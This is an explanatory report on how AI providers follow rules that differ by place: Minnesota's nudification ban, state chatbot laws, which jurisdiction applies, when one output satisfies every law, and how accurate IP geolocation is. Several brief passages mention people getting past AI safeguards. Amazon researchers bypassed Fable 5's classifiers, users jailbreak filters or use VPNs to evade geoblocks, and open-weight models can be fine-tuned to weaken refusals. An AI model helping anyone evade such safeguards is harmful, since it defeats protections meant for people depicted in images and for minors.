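# Can AI models follow different rules in different places, and what happens when they cannot?

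## The problem: one model, many sets of rules

In the summer of 2026, xAI restricted the image tools of its chatbot, Grok, only for users in Minnesota, because that state had banned software that turns pictures of real people into fake nudes, Ticong reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (2026). On June 12 that year, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, switched off its two newest models for every customer because a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

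In both cases a government had decided that some people could have something from an AI model and others could not, while the company was offering much the same product to everybody. Such restrictions are multiplying, and they differ from one government to another. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) covers more than 40 regulatory documents from the European Union, US states, China, Japan and South Korea, and finds that a single decision by an AI system can break several regulations at once, with penalties that add up.

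Much of what those documents require is paperwork. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, for instance, a company keeps each model's documentation up to date and keeps old versions for ten years. Paperwork causes little trouble across borders, since a file written for Brussels changes nothing for a user in Texas. A behavioral rule, meaning a law on what an AI system must, may or must not output or do, such as Minnesota's ban, is much harder to confine to one place. The order to Anthropic concerned access rather than output, but it raised the same practical question of whether a provider (the company that runs a model and offers it to others) can obey a rule only for the people the rule covers.

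### The model and the service around it

Strictly speaking, a model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers set these numbers through training, in which a computer adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. The numbers then stay the same unless the model is trained further. The file does the same kind of computation in Minneapolis as in Mumbai, and it has no information about the user's location unless the input includes it.

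People use a service that the provider builds around the model file. The service includes an app or website, accounts and billing, and usually an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The provider also writes instructions about how the model should behave and places them before the user's first message, normally where the user can't see them. Filters check incoming requests or outgoing answers.

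Two products can differ a great deal even when they share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two such products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at launch only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check an exchange for signs of a harmful cybersecurity task. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the service notifies the user and passes the request to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8.

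A provider can also change a filter quickly. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic took roughly two weeks to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also raised more false alarms on ordinary coding work. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A filter built for one state's law would presumably also block some lawful images there in order to catch the unlawful ones.

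Some of a model's behavior comes from its training rather than from the service. Anthropic also trains its models to decline dangerous requests, and the effects of that training remain wherever the parameters are used. Some legal rules apply to training too. The EU code's copyright chapter directs companies to avoid certain websites when they gather training data. Kyrychenko and colleagues interpret that duty as worldwide. On their reading, a US company that trained its model on a pirate site run from Ukraine could not sell its services in the EU. To follow such a rule only in Europe, a provider would have to train a second model for everyone else. A ban on one kind of picture is easier to limit to one place, since the provider can often comply by using a filter there.

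### Hosted models and open-weight models

A hosted model's parameters sit on servers that the provider controls, and every request passes through those servers. The provider can therefore handle each request differently. Before returning an answer, it can look up the account, estimate where the user is, choose a set of instructions, turn on a filter, send the request to a different model or return an error instead.

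The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded such a change as it happened. On the evening of June 12, he ran a script that sent the word "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The thirty-sixth attempt, shortly before 7 p.m. Pacific time, got a friendly reply. The thirty-seventh, a minute later, got an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8. Anthropic had ended his access by changing something on its servers, without any change to his computer. The company could have applied the same switch only to some users if it had known which users the order covered.

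The provider does not always deal with the user directly, because many companies build their own products on another firm's model through its API. European law calls some of these companies "downstream providers", meaning firms that integrate a general-purpose model into their own AI system. A request from a downstream provider's app may reach the model's servers through that firm's servers, without any information about where the user is. One firm may then be able to change the model's behavior while another knows the customer, and they would have to cooperate to follow a local rule.

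An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Requests to a downloaded copy do not pass through the developer's servers, so the developer cannot check the user's location, add a filter or shut off access. The user writes the instructions and decides whether to use any filters. With some skill, the user can also train the model further to weaken any refusals the developer built in. The developer can publish a new version, but it cannot replace copies that people have already downloaded.

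The EU code already allows for this difference. Companies that sign it commit to preventing their models from producing output that infringes copyright when other firms build on them. Kyrychenko and colleagues explain that for a model under an open-source licence, the code only requires the accompanying documentation to prohibit infringing uses. This requirement is much weaker than prevention, but the developer can meet it.

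The part of Minnesota's statute that the state quotes in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) doesn't distinguish between using a model and downloading it. It lists "access, download, or use" together. A state can forbid a company to offer a download, but it has much less control over the copies that people already have.

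An open-weight model can also be hosted, depending on who runs it. A company that downloads one and offers it to customers from its own servers can filter requests by place as well as any other host. Local rules are harder to apply when a person runs the model at home.

### What it takes to follow a local rule locally

Tailoring means making a model behave differently for users in different places. It requires three things of a provider and can fail at any of them.

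The provider has to know which place's law applies to a request. Usually that means geolocation, which is inferring a user's location from network addresses, device signals or records such as a billing address. But a law may depend on something other than the user's location. A legislature could write a rule for people who are in the state at that moment, for people who live there, or for anyone who makes a fake picture of a resident. The June order applied by nationality and covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, so even perfect location data would not have been enough for Anthropic to determine which Claude users to cut off.

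The provider also has to change the model's behavior to match the rule, which is easier when the forbidden behavior is separate from everything else the model does. Minnesota's lawyers emphasized that xAI itself had described Grok's image editing as a feature it can deactivate selectively. Turning off a feature is about the easiest way to adapt a model to a local rule. When a rule limits what a chatbot may say about a subject in ordinary conversation, the provider has no feature to turn off and must rely on instructions and filters that will sometimes misfire.

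The provider also has to keep users from evading the restriction. Users can hide their location with a VPN, a service that relays traffic through another server and can make a user in Saint Paul appear to be in Chicago or Oslo. They can also trick the filter, which is called jailbreaking. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to this. Providers can also take evaders to court. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), xAI has begun to sue users who, it alleges, evaded Grok's blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent. Finally, users can download an open-weight model instead, which the provider of the hosted service cannot control.

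No provider will manage all of this perfectly, so the penalties it faces depend heavily on how much failure the law allows. Minnesota's statute carries penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Suppose Minnesotans send a hosted model a million forbidden requests in a year and the provider's checks stop 99.99% of them. If a court counted each of the remaining hundred as a violation and imposed the maximum penalty, the provider would owe $50 million. Under a law that required only reasonable precautions, the same provider might owe nothing.

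### Four responses

A provider that faces a behavioral rule in one place has four courses open to it.

The provider can tailor its model to each place's rules. Users elsewhere then notice no change, and the provider bears the cost and the risk of error just described. Providers usually tailor by geoblocking, which means refusing a service or feature to users who appear to be in a given place.

A provider can apply the strictest rule to all its users. This is uniform strict compliance, and lawyers often call it the strictest common denominator. The provider no longer needs to know where users are, and they gain nothing by using a VPN, though jailbreaks still matter. People in other places lose something that their own legislatures never forbade. The approach works only if one rule is the strictest. If one country requires an answer that another prohibits, no single behavior satisfies both,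 and the provider must choose one of the other responses.

A provider can withdraw the product or feature instead of adapting it. Withdrawing from a single place saves only the work of adapting the model, because the provider still has to identify the users there and block them. It can avoid telling users apart only by withdrawing from everyone, as Anthropic chose to do in June.

A provider can also ignore the rule. It may think the authorities will never notice, have no staff or assets within their reach, or have never heard of the law. Ignoring the rule is more attractive when the state cannot detect a breach or cannot punish it.

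Companies combine these four options. In January 2026, the social network X, which carries Grok, announced that it was limiting edits that put real people into revealing clothing and would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear, according to California Insider's *Tennessee Minors Sue Musk’s xAI, Alleging Grok Generated Sexually Explicit Images*. A provider can also ask a court to strike down the rule, as xAI did in Minnesota. But a lawsuit takes months or years, and the company still has to choose one of the four options in the meantime.

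### Who makes the rules in the United States

Much of the conflict over local AI rules is taking place inside the United States. Each of the fifty states has its own legislature, governor and courts, and a general power to make laws for the people and businesses within its borders. A state does not need the federal government's permission to regulate AI.

Congress, the national legislature, may act only on subjects that the Constitution gives it. One of these is commerce among the states, which plainly includes an AI service that customers buy all over the country. Under what lawyers call preemption, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can go further and bar the states from regulating a subject at all.

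As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law preempting state AI laws. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described a bipartisan House proposal from June. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's congressional elections, though she thinks the election results could lead to a federal standard.

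Whether the president or federal agencies can override state AI laws without Congress is disputed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Its argument is strong for a president acting alone, who cannot repeal a state's statute, but weaker for agencies, because their regulations can override state law where Congress has given them the authority.

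Federal courts are the other check on the states. A company that thinks a state law violates the US Constitution can sue in a federal district court, appeal to a regional court of appeals, and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Companies challenging internet laws mostly rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits state laws burdening interstate commerce even where Congress has not acted. No court has comparable authority over countries, so a provider facing conflicting rules in, for example, China and the US cannot ask a single court to resolve the conflict.

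A court can also suspend a state law while a case is still going on, and the Minnesota ban shows how quickly this can happen. Lawmakers passed the ban by 197 votes to 1, and it took effect on August 1, 2026. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a federal district judge refused to suspend it on September 4. On October 2, after the law had been in force for two months, a federal appeals court put it on hold until further notice, without a final ruling on whether it is constitutional, MPR News reported.

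## What the differing laws ask a model to do

Few state AI laws tell a company what its product may produce, as Minnesota's does. State legislatures considered 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 136, of which 26 directly regulated AI companies. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) takes these figures from MultiState, a company that tracks legislation. Many AI laws do other things, such as fund research or set rules for government agencies.

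Hayden also counted 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. He found that 33 of them, from 12 states, impose duties on AI developers or on businesses that deploy AI. He was answering the White House adviser David Sacks, who had complained that fifty states were going in fifty directions. Hayden argues that the state laws show a growing consensus that Congress could adopt. He accepts that a narrowly worded federal law overriding some of them could be useful.

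His count stops at the end of 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had laws on companion chatbots by September. Three were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

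How hard the laws are to follow together depends more on their wording than on their number. A provider can obey fifty laws that ban the same thing as easily as one, but it cannot obey two laws that require opposite things of the same answer.

### Seven laws

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services" to "the public in this State", including through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts them. The act defines therapy as a service "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health, which could cover an ordinary chatbot that comforts someone after a divorce. But it exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so a general chatbot is probably safe as long as it doesn't present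 itself as a therapist. The General Assembly lists the act as in force since August 1, 2025, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

California allows companion chatbots but attaches duties to them. SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers a chatbot that gives human-like replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The test is what the chatbot can do, whatever its maker sells it for, so a general assistant may qualify. The duties fall on an "operator", meaning anyone who makes such a chatbot "available to a user in the state". An operator must:

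- tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human;
- maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images.

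SB 243 is in force, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. In September 2026 California added a second chatbot law. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors may use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

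The first of New York's two laws, from 2025, applies to an "AI companion", meaning a system that remembers past conversations, asks emotional questions without prompting, and keeps up a dialogue about the user's personal life. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines the user as someone who uses the companion "for personal use within the state". Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires the companion to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The operator must also notify users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. This notification duty began on November 5, 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

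New York's second law goes much further in restricting what a chatbot may say. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers nearly any generative AI system that holds a conversation, apart from narrow business tools. It bars operators from providing twelve "unsafe" features to minors in the state. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, present outputs as its own opinions, suggest that it has human emotions, or encourage the minor to keep their conversations secret. It also may not use health or personal information that the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

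The same law makes the restricted version the default. An operator must use an approved method to establish that a user in New York is not a minor before turning on any of the twelve features for that user. Ticking a box marked "over 18" is not enough. An adult who skips the age check therefore gets the same chatbot as a child. The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation.

Texas's HB 149 is much less specific. Hayden describes it as prohibiting AI systems from encouraging self-harm, harm to others or criminal activity. The prohibition is not limited to children or companion chatbots. National Law Review's *The Fragmentation Problem* (2025) gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2026.

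The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by their use. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied how the Act applies to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with outside tools. They argue that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that answers customers' questions mostly has to meet transparency rules. One that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk and faces a much longer list of requirements, even if it runs on the same model. A provider selling into Europe can therefore face different rules from one request to the next, even when its users stay in the same place.

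### Which place's law applies

A provider that wants to follow these rules only where they apply has to work out which of them cover a given message. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems to comply with the law, lists several locations that could determine jurisdiction. They include where the system operates, where its servers are, and where the developer, the deployer, the user or the people affected by the system's actions are. The paper leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among these.

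A provider cannot choose among the triggers in the table, because each legislature has already chosen its own, and several can apply to the same message. For example, a 16-year-old who lives in Los Angeles might be visiting a cousin in Buffalo, New York, in January 2027 when she asks a chatbot how to help a friend in Chicago who has stopped eating and refuses to see a counselor. In this example, the provider knows her age.

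New York's 2026 law plainly applies while she is in Buffalo, even though she lives in California. It covers users in the state, and it treats conduct as wholly outside New York if the user is "physically located outside of the state". If she told the chatbot about her friend last week, the law probably bars it from using that information during her visit, because the information came from an earlier session and is arguably a matter personal to her. The restriction ends when she flies home.

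California's SB 243 is less clear. Its definition of an operator requires a user in the state, and this provider has many. But the duties toward minors apply to any user the operator "knows is a minor", without repeating the words "in the state". Read literally, the law still requires the three-hour reminder while the girl is in Buffalo, though a court might well decide that the legislature meant only users in California. Sending the reminder takes almost no effort, so a provider would be wise to do it either way.

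Illinois's act probably does not apply, because the provider is offering its service to someone in Buffalo, not to "the public in this State". That holds even if she phones her friend and reads out the chatbot's advice. The act could apply if the friend opened the chatbot in Chicago and the service amounted to therapy.

| Possible trigger | State it points to in this case | Example of a law that uses it |
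|---|---|---|
| Where the user is at that moment | New York | New York's 2026 law for minors |
| Where the provider offers the service | All three, if the service is national | Illinois's therapy act |
| Where the user lives | California | Colorado's 2024 AI act, in part |
| Where the person affected is | Illinois | None of the chatbot and therapy laws above |
| Where the developer or the servers are | Possibly none of the three | None of the chatbot and therapy laws above |

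The entry for Colorado comes from National Law Review, which describes that act as covering companies that do business in the state or direct products at its residents. A provider needs different information to determine where a user lives than to determine where she is. A network address in Buffalo is good evidence that the girl is in New York, but it doesn't show where she lives. A billing address in Los Angeles is good evidence that she lives in California, but it doesn't show where she is now.

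Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI system could determine which place's law applies from live location data, account information, or a contract that specifies the governing law. It could then look up the local rules in a regularly updated database or find them in its instructions. The contract is the weakest of the three sources because New York's 2026 law voids any term that waives or burdens enforcement of its rules. A clause in the terms of service choosing Texas law, for example, would be unlikely to protect an operator from New York's attorney general.

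### When one answer can satisfy every place

A provider can avoid sorting users by place if some single way of behaving is lawful in all of them. Whether one exists is a question about sets. For a given request from a given kind of user, let P_j be the set of outputs that place j permits. "Output" has to include everything the service does in response, such as showing a notice or alerting a parent. A single output satisfies all n places only if it belongs to every one of the sets, so the provider needs

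P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ ≠ ∅

which means that the sets have at least one member in common. The condition has to hold for every request the service might receive. If it fails for one of them, the provider must tailor, withdraw or break a law somewhere.

Bans alone never make the intersection empty, because refusal remains in every P_j. A ban removes some outputs, but a service that declines to answer has not produced anything forbidden. If fifty states each banned a different kind of picture, an image tool that drew none of them would be lawful in all fifty.

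A model cannot comply with a duty to answer by refusing. Suppose one state required chatbots to tell users where they could get an abortion and another state prohibited it. No response could comply with both laws. Two duties can usually be combined, since a chatbot can show a notice and also give a crisis number. They conflict only if fulfilling one makes it impossible to fulfill the other.

Comparing laws two at a time can miss a conflict. For example, three states might each require a warning label to use exactly one of two approved wordings. The first state accepts wording A or B, the second B or C, and the third A or C. Any two states share an approved wording, but no wording is acceptable in all three.

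Even when a model can comply with every state's law at once, the laws together may allow it to do very little, and in the worst case it can only refuse. If one state bans romantic role-play and another bans advice about medication, a service that follows both laws everywhere offers neither, so its users face stricter limits than any single legislature passed.

It is also unclear exactly what belongs in each set. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A provider that can't tell whether "I'm glad you asked" counts as flattery will avoid anything that might, which shrinks the usable set further.

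Most duties in current chatbot laws are weaker than the imagined duty to answer questions about abortion, because they apply only to companies that choose to offer a chatbot. New York makes it unlawful to provide a companion "unless" it has a protocol for suicidal users. Tobey and colleagues note that the twelve states usually make these protocols a precondition for offering the product. A provider that cannot comply with two states' rules at once can therefore always stop offering its chatbot in one of them.

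### Do the present laws conflict?

The rules on reminders nest, meaning that whoever meets the stricter one has also met the others. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the intervals for eleven states:

| States | Reminder that the user is talking to an AI |
|---|---|
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | Every three hours, for minors |
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours, for all users |
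| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors |

A provider that reminds minors every hour and adults every three hours meets the interval in all eleven, because each law sets only the longest gap allowed between reminders. The contents differ slightly, since California requires providers to tell minors that they should take a break and New York requires a notice at the start, but one message can include both.

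Much of the supposed conflict among state laws concerns paperwork. National Law Review argues that the states have created "fundamentally incompatible compliance obligations", and its main example is a national lender that uses generative AI for credit decisions. Colorado requires an assessment of whether the system discriminates, California requires disclosure of training data, and Texas requires records showing that the developer did not intend to discriminate. The lender could write all three documents, so the obligations are not incompatible, but the expense is a fair complaint because the work would take several teams and a lot of lawyers' time. Hayden is closer to the truth here, although his evidence that legislatures share the same concerns doesn't show that their definitions match.

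A company that runs a companion app with no therapists involved can follow New York's duty to detect suicidal thoughts everywhere without breaking Illinois's limit on detecting mental states. Under the Illinois act, a licensed professional may not allow AI to "detect emotions or mental states", and wanting to die is surely a mental state, but this part of the act applies only to licensed professionals. The two rules could conflict for an Illinois psychologist who gave her clients a companion app to use between sessions, if one of them opened it on a trip to New York. She could comply with both by not offering the app.

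A harder case involves memory. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require chatbots to escalate their response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law calls for "additional intervention" if a user goes on expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, gets a hotline number, and writes the same thing on Wednesday. The chatbot has to use Monday's message to recognize the repetition. New York's 2026 law forbids that for minors, because the message is more than twelve hours old and from an earlier session.

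A court could remove the problem by reading Oregon's rule as covering only repetition within one conversation. If it didn't, a provider could still satisfy both states by giving every user the stronger response the first time, so the chatbot wouldn't need to remember anything. But Oregon also requires providers to base the additional step on "clinical best practices and expertise", and clinicians might object to treating a first ambiguous remark like a fifth explicit one. One policy could therefore probably satisfy both states, but it may well be worse for some users than either state's rule alone. To avoid that policy, a provider would have to turn off this kind of memory for minors in New York and leave it on for minors in Oregon.

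For now, providers can easily comply with both California's new duty to alert parents and the other chatbot laws. New York's list of unsafe features does not forbid such alerts, so a provider could send them about any minor in the country, although teenagers in other states would lose some privacy that their own legislatures had not taken away. But duties to inform third parties are the most likely to conflict with laws elsewhere, because privacy laws commonly restrict such disclosures. If another state gave teenagers a right to talk to a chatbot about their mental health in confidence, a provider could no longer use the same policy in both states and would have to know which state each teenager was in.

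## How a service infers where a user is, and how often it is wrong

Whenever a phone or laptop sends a request to a chatbot, it includes an IP address, a number the service needs to return an answer. The user doesn't have to agree to share it. Most services start from this number when they want to know where a user is.

A telephone number begins with a country code and often an area code, so anyone can roughly place it on a map. APNIC, the body that hands out IP addresses in Asia and the Pacific, explains in *Where are you?* (2025) that IP addresses are not ordered by place in this way. A service therefore has to look the address up in a database, and several companies sell or give away such databases.

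### Building the address databases

MaxMind, one of the best-known of these companies, starts with the records of regional registries such as APNIC. The records list the organization that holds each block of addresses and its country. But a company with its head office in Dallas may use its addresses in Tulsa, so MaxMind also looks at how networks route traffic and at the names engineers give their equipment, which often include airport codes. It also accepts corrections from people who write in.

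MaxMind also uses the time a machine takes to reply. A signal in a fiber-optic cable covers roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a computer in Chicago gets a reply within two milliseconds of sending a request, the machine that replied is at most 200 kilometers away and can't be in Minneapolis. MaxMind then uses a set of rules to weigh the conflicting evidence and choose one best estimate.

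Network operators can publish the locations of their own IP addresses in a text file called a geofeed. Each line lists a block of addresses with a country, a region such as a state, and a city. Gasser and Beverly (2026), in *Geoflaw*, downloaded every geofeed they could find, once a week for three months. By November 2026 they had more than 5,000 files covering 1.6 million blocks of addresses. Each week between 12% and 20% of the links failed, and about a fifth of the working links led to a file that broke the standard format. The most common fault was an invalid region code, which makes it harder to apply a state law.

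Contradictions between files were much rarer. About 3,800 blocks had seriously conflicting locations in different files, and in a third of those cases the countries differed. One block was listed in Sydney in one file and in Singapore in another. Gasser works for IPinfo, a competitor of MaxMind, so he has some interest in showing that free files need checking, though anyone can test whether a link works.

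Databases also go out of date when operators sell blocks of addresses to each other. *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026) gives the example of a block that moves from Asia to Europe, which may stay listed in Asia for weeks or months. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee concerned with the internet's long-term design, held the workshop in December 2025. Some companies are much better than others at noticing when blocks move. *WHEREIS* (2026) examined addresses that networks were using outside the world region where they had registered them. IPinfo placed 65% to 92% of these correctly, depending on the region, while another company, DB-IP, placed only 7% to 38%.

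The databases also differ in what they are meant to locate. MaxMind tries to locate the person using the device. Akamai, which delivers web content from servers around the world, mainly wants to know where the user's traffic joins the public internet, because that determines which of its servers is closest. For somebody on a VPN, the two places can be a continent apart. APNIC warns that companies sometimes buy location data to make a service faster and then reuse it to comply with the law. The data may then correctly show where the traffic joins the internet but not where the user is.

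### Asking the device, the bank card or the user

A phone can locate itself much more precisely than any database can. GPS is accurate to about five meters when the phone has a clear view of the sky. Indoors, the phone can compare the Wi-Fi networks and cell towers around it, and the strength of each signal, with a map of known positions. A website gets this position through the browser and an app gets it through the phone's operating system. Both need the user's permission.

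Users can refuse to share their location or fake it. APNIC reports that apps for faking a GPS position have tens of millions of downloads. Services that have to be sure where a user is, such as licensed betting apps, therefore check several signals against each other.

A provider also has a billing address for each paying customer, but not for the many people who use a chatbot free. It can also ask users where they live. Pew Research Center compared people's stated locations with their IP addresses in a study of online polls. Among respondents who said they lived outside the United States, only 12% had a foreign IP address. Some of the rest may have been using VPNs, but more likely, many were clicking through the survey without caring what they answered. People who want a feature that their state has banned would have more reason to give a false answer.

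| Signal | Cost to the provider | Consent | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address lookup | Very low, and some databases are free | None | A rough area |
| Wi-Fi and cell towers | Some engineering, and the loss of users who refuse | Permission on the device | Often the building |
| GPS | The same | Permission on the device | The spot, to within about five meters outdoors |
| Billing address | Nothing extra for paying customers | The customer supplies it in order to pay | Usually a home address, whether or not the customer is there |
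| Stated residence | Almost nothing | The user decides whether to answer | Whatever the user chooses to claim |

To apply a state's law, a provider only needs to know which state a person is in. A GPS reading can also show that the person is at a clinic, or at someone else's house at two in the morning. Laouar writes in *Rethinking Geolocation on the Internet* that device location is highly reliable but far more precise than most services need. Once a company has the coordinates, the technology does little to limit how it uses them, and APNIC points out that the company could sell them.

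A careful provider could write its app so that the phone converts the coordinates into the name of a state and sends only that, but users would have to trust the app. Laouar and his colleagues want to remove the need for that trust by having an outside authority check a device's location and issue it with digital tokens. The device could then show a token that proves only that it is in Minnesota. The researchers haven't yet built a working prototype, and they leave open who would run the authority, which would learn every user's location. Laouar thinks the role would appeal to governments, but some users may oppose the idea for that reason.

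IP lookup reveals less, but users can't refuse it and mostly don't know about it. Iyengar and colleagues call it an "abuse of network-layer metadata", since engineers designed IP addresses to deliver traffic, not to track people.

AI services can also infer where users are from what they tell the chatbot. Someone who asks whether school is closed for snow in Duluth, for example, is probably in or near Duluth. A provider could search for such clues to decide which law applies to a user, but it would have to search private conversations and would learn much else about the user in the process.

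### How accurate the lookups are

The newest measurement is the least useful for judging an AI service, because it tested only machines that stay in one place, while users can carry their devices across state lines. *Through the Looking Glass* (October 2026) tested how well databases locate looking glasses, which are servers that network operators let the public use to test connections. IPinfo did best, placing 78.3% of them in the right city.

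*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, May 2026) studies connections closer to those of ordinary users. The researchers collected 37,302 observations from 175 countries, each with a known IP address and true location. Some came from small measuring devices that volunteers plug into their home or office networks, and the rest from internet speed tests at schools. The researchers looked up each address in four databases.

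All four databases gave the wrong country less than 1% of the time. Depending on the database, the median error was 3 to 16 kilometers on fixed lines, such as home broadband, and 179 to 207 kilometers on mobile networks. An error as large as the mobile ones can show a user in Minneapolis as being in Wisconsin or Iowa. Errors exceeded 100 kilometers in 8% to 22% of observations in the Americas, 9% to 20% in Europe, 53% to 61% in Asia and 66% to 72% in Africa.

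The error rates in the study by Nabi and colleagues could be too low or too high for the United States. The study excluded every address that appeared in more than one place, to avoid shared addresses and VPNs, so a service that has to handle all its users should expect more mistakes. But nearly all the mobile locations were schools in poorer countries, and American phones may be located more accurately. The paper gives no error rate for US states.

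Replacing the free version of one database with the company's commercial version reduced the median error only from 19 to 17 kilometers, and didn't reduce it on mobile networks. The databases' measures of uncertainty can also be unreliable. MaxMind attaches a radius to each estimate to indicate its uncertainty, but in 51% of the observations the true location lay outside it.

The best available figure for states comes from a vendor, MaxMind. Its *Geolocation accuracy* estimates that its products correctly identify a user's country 99.8% of the time, the state of a US address about 80% of the time, and the US city, to within 50 kilometers, 66% of the time. *IP geolocation accuracy* gives a range of 55% to 80% for states and provinces across countries. *GeoIP® accuracy comparison for locations worldwide* reports that 62% of US addresses are placed within 50 kilometers of the right location,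 31% are placed in a city farther away, and 6% have no city in the database.

MaxMind tests its accuracy on the IP addresses of web users whose locations it knows, but outsiders can't check how typical those users are. *IP Geolocation Accuracy*, from InfoSniper, another lookup company, gives an accuracy of 70% to 85% for identifying a user's state or region. This estimate isn't fully independent of MaxMind's, because InfoSniper cites MaxMind for some of its American figures.

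The country figure is better supported, since Nabi and colleagues independently reached almost the same result. The workshop's own estimate was more cautious, at above 95%. On either figure, a provider can do fairly well at following French law in France with a simple lookup, as long as users aren't trying to hide their location, but one that wants to follow Minnesota law in Minnesota may get one person in five wrong.

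### Why states are so hard

Most errors within a country come from how networks are laid out, which a better database can't change. Ipregistry's *Mobile IP Geolocation Really Is Worse* explains that a cell tower passes a phone's message across the phone company's private network to a gateway, which may be hundreds of kilometers away. The message gets its public address there, so the database locates the gateway instead of the phone. A customer in Rochester, Minnesota, whose carrier uses a gateway in Chicago appears to be in Illinois.

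Some home internet providers have the same problem. Ipregistry's *Utah's New VPN Law* reports that Comcast and Lumen serve customers in many states through shared equipment. It also reports that Utah wrote its law to cover people who are physically in the state, whatever their IP address suggests. Blackford (2025), writing as an internet provider in *IPinfo Geolocation Advice Needed*, suspected that IPinfo misplaced his customers because it was measuring the hub of his network instead of the customer's end, which he said was "usually two to three states away". Other databases located his customers where he said they were.

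Carriers also make many customers share one public address, because there aren't enough of the older kind of address. A database has only one location for that address, so if the customers are in different states, it must be wrong about some of them. Most databases assign one location to a whole range of addresses, and Nabi and colleagues found that about 70% of the mobile ranges they could check covered areas more than 100 kilometers across. According to MaxMind, a mobile address can pass between users hundreds of kilometers apart within minutes.

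Users in towns on a state border are hard to place in the right state, even on a good fixed line. Fargo, North Dakota, and Moorhead, Minnesota, face each other across a river. A lookup that puts a Moorhead student in Fargo is off by a few kilometers. It would count as correct in MaxMind's city figures, which allow an error of up to 50 kilometers, but it is wrong for the purposes of Minnesota's law. Phones near national borders have the same problem, and participants at the December workshop described devices whose apparent location kept jumping between two countries.

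Satellite internet puts users much farther from the network's ground equipment. Starlink, the largest such service, serves many of its French customers through connection points in Germany, Italy or Britain. It publishes a geofeed to correct for this, but APNIC found that the file appears to list where customers signed their contracts. A family that takes its dish from Minnesota to Arizona for the winter would still appear to be in Minnesota. Nabi and colleagues also found one of the few large groups of country errors on satellite connections, where two of the databases each placed 167 observations from Fiji in the United States.

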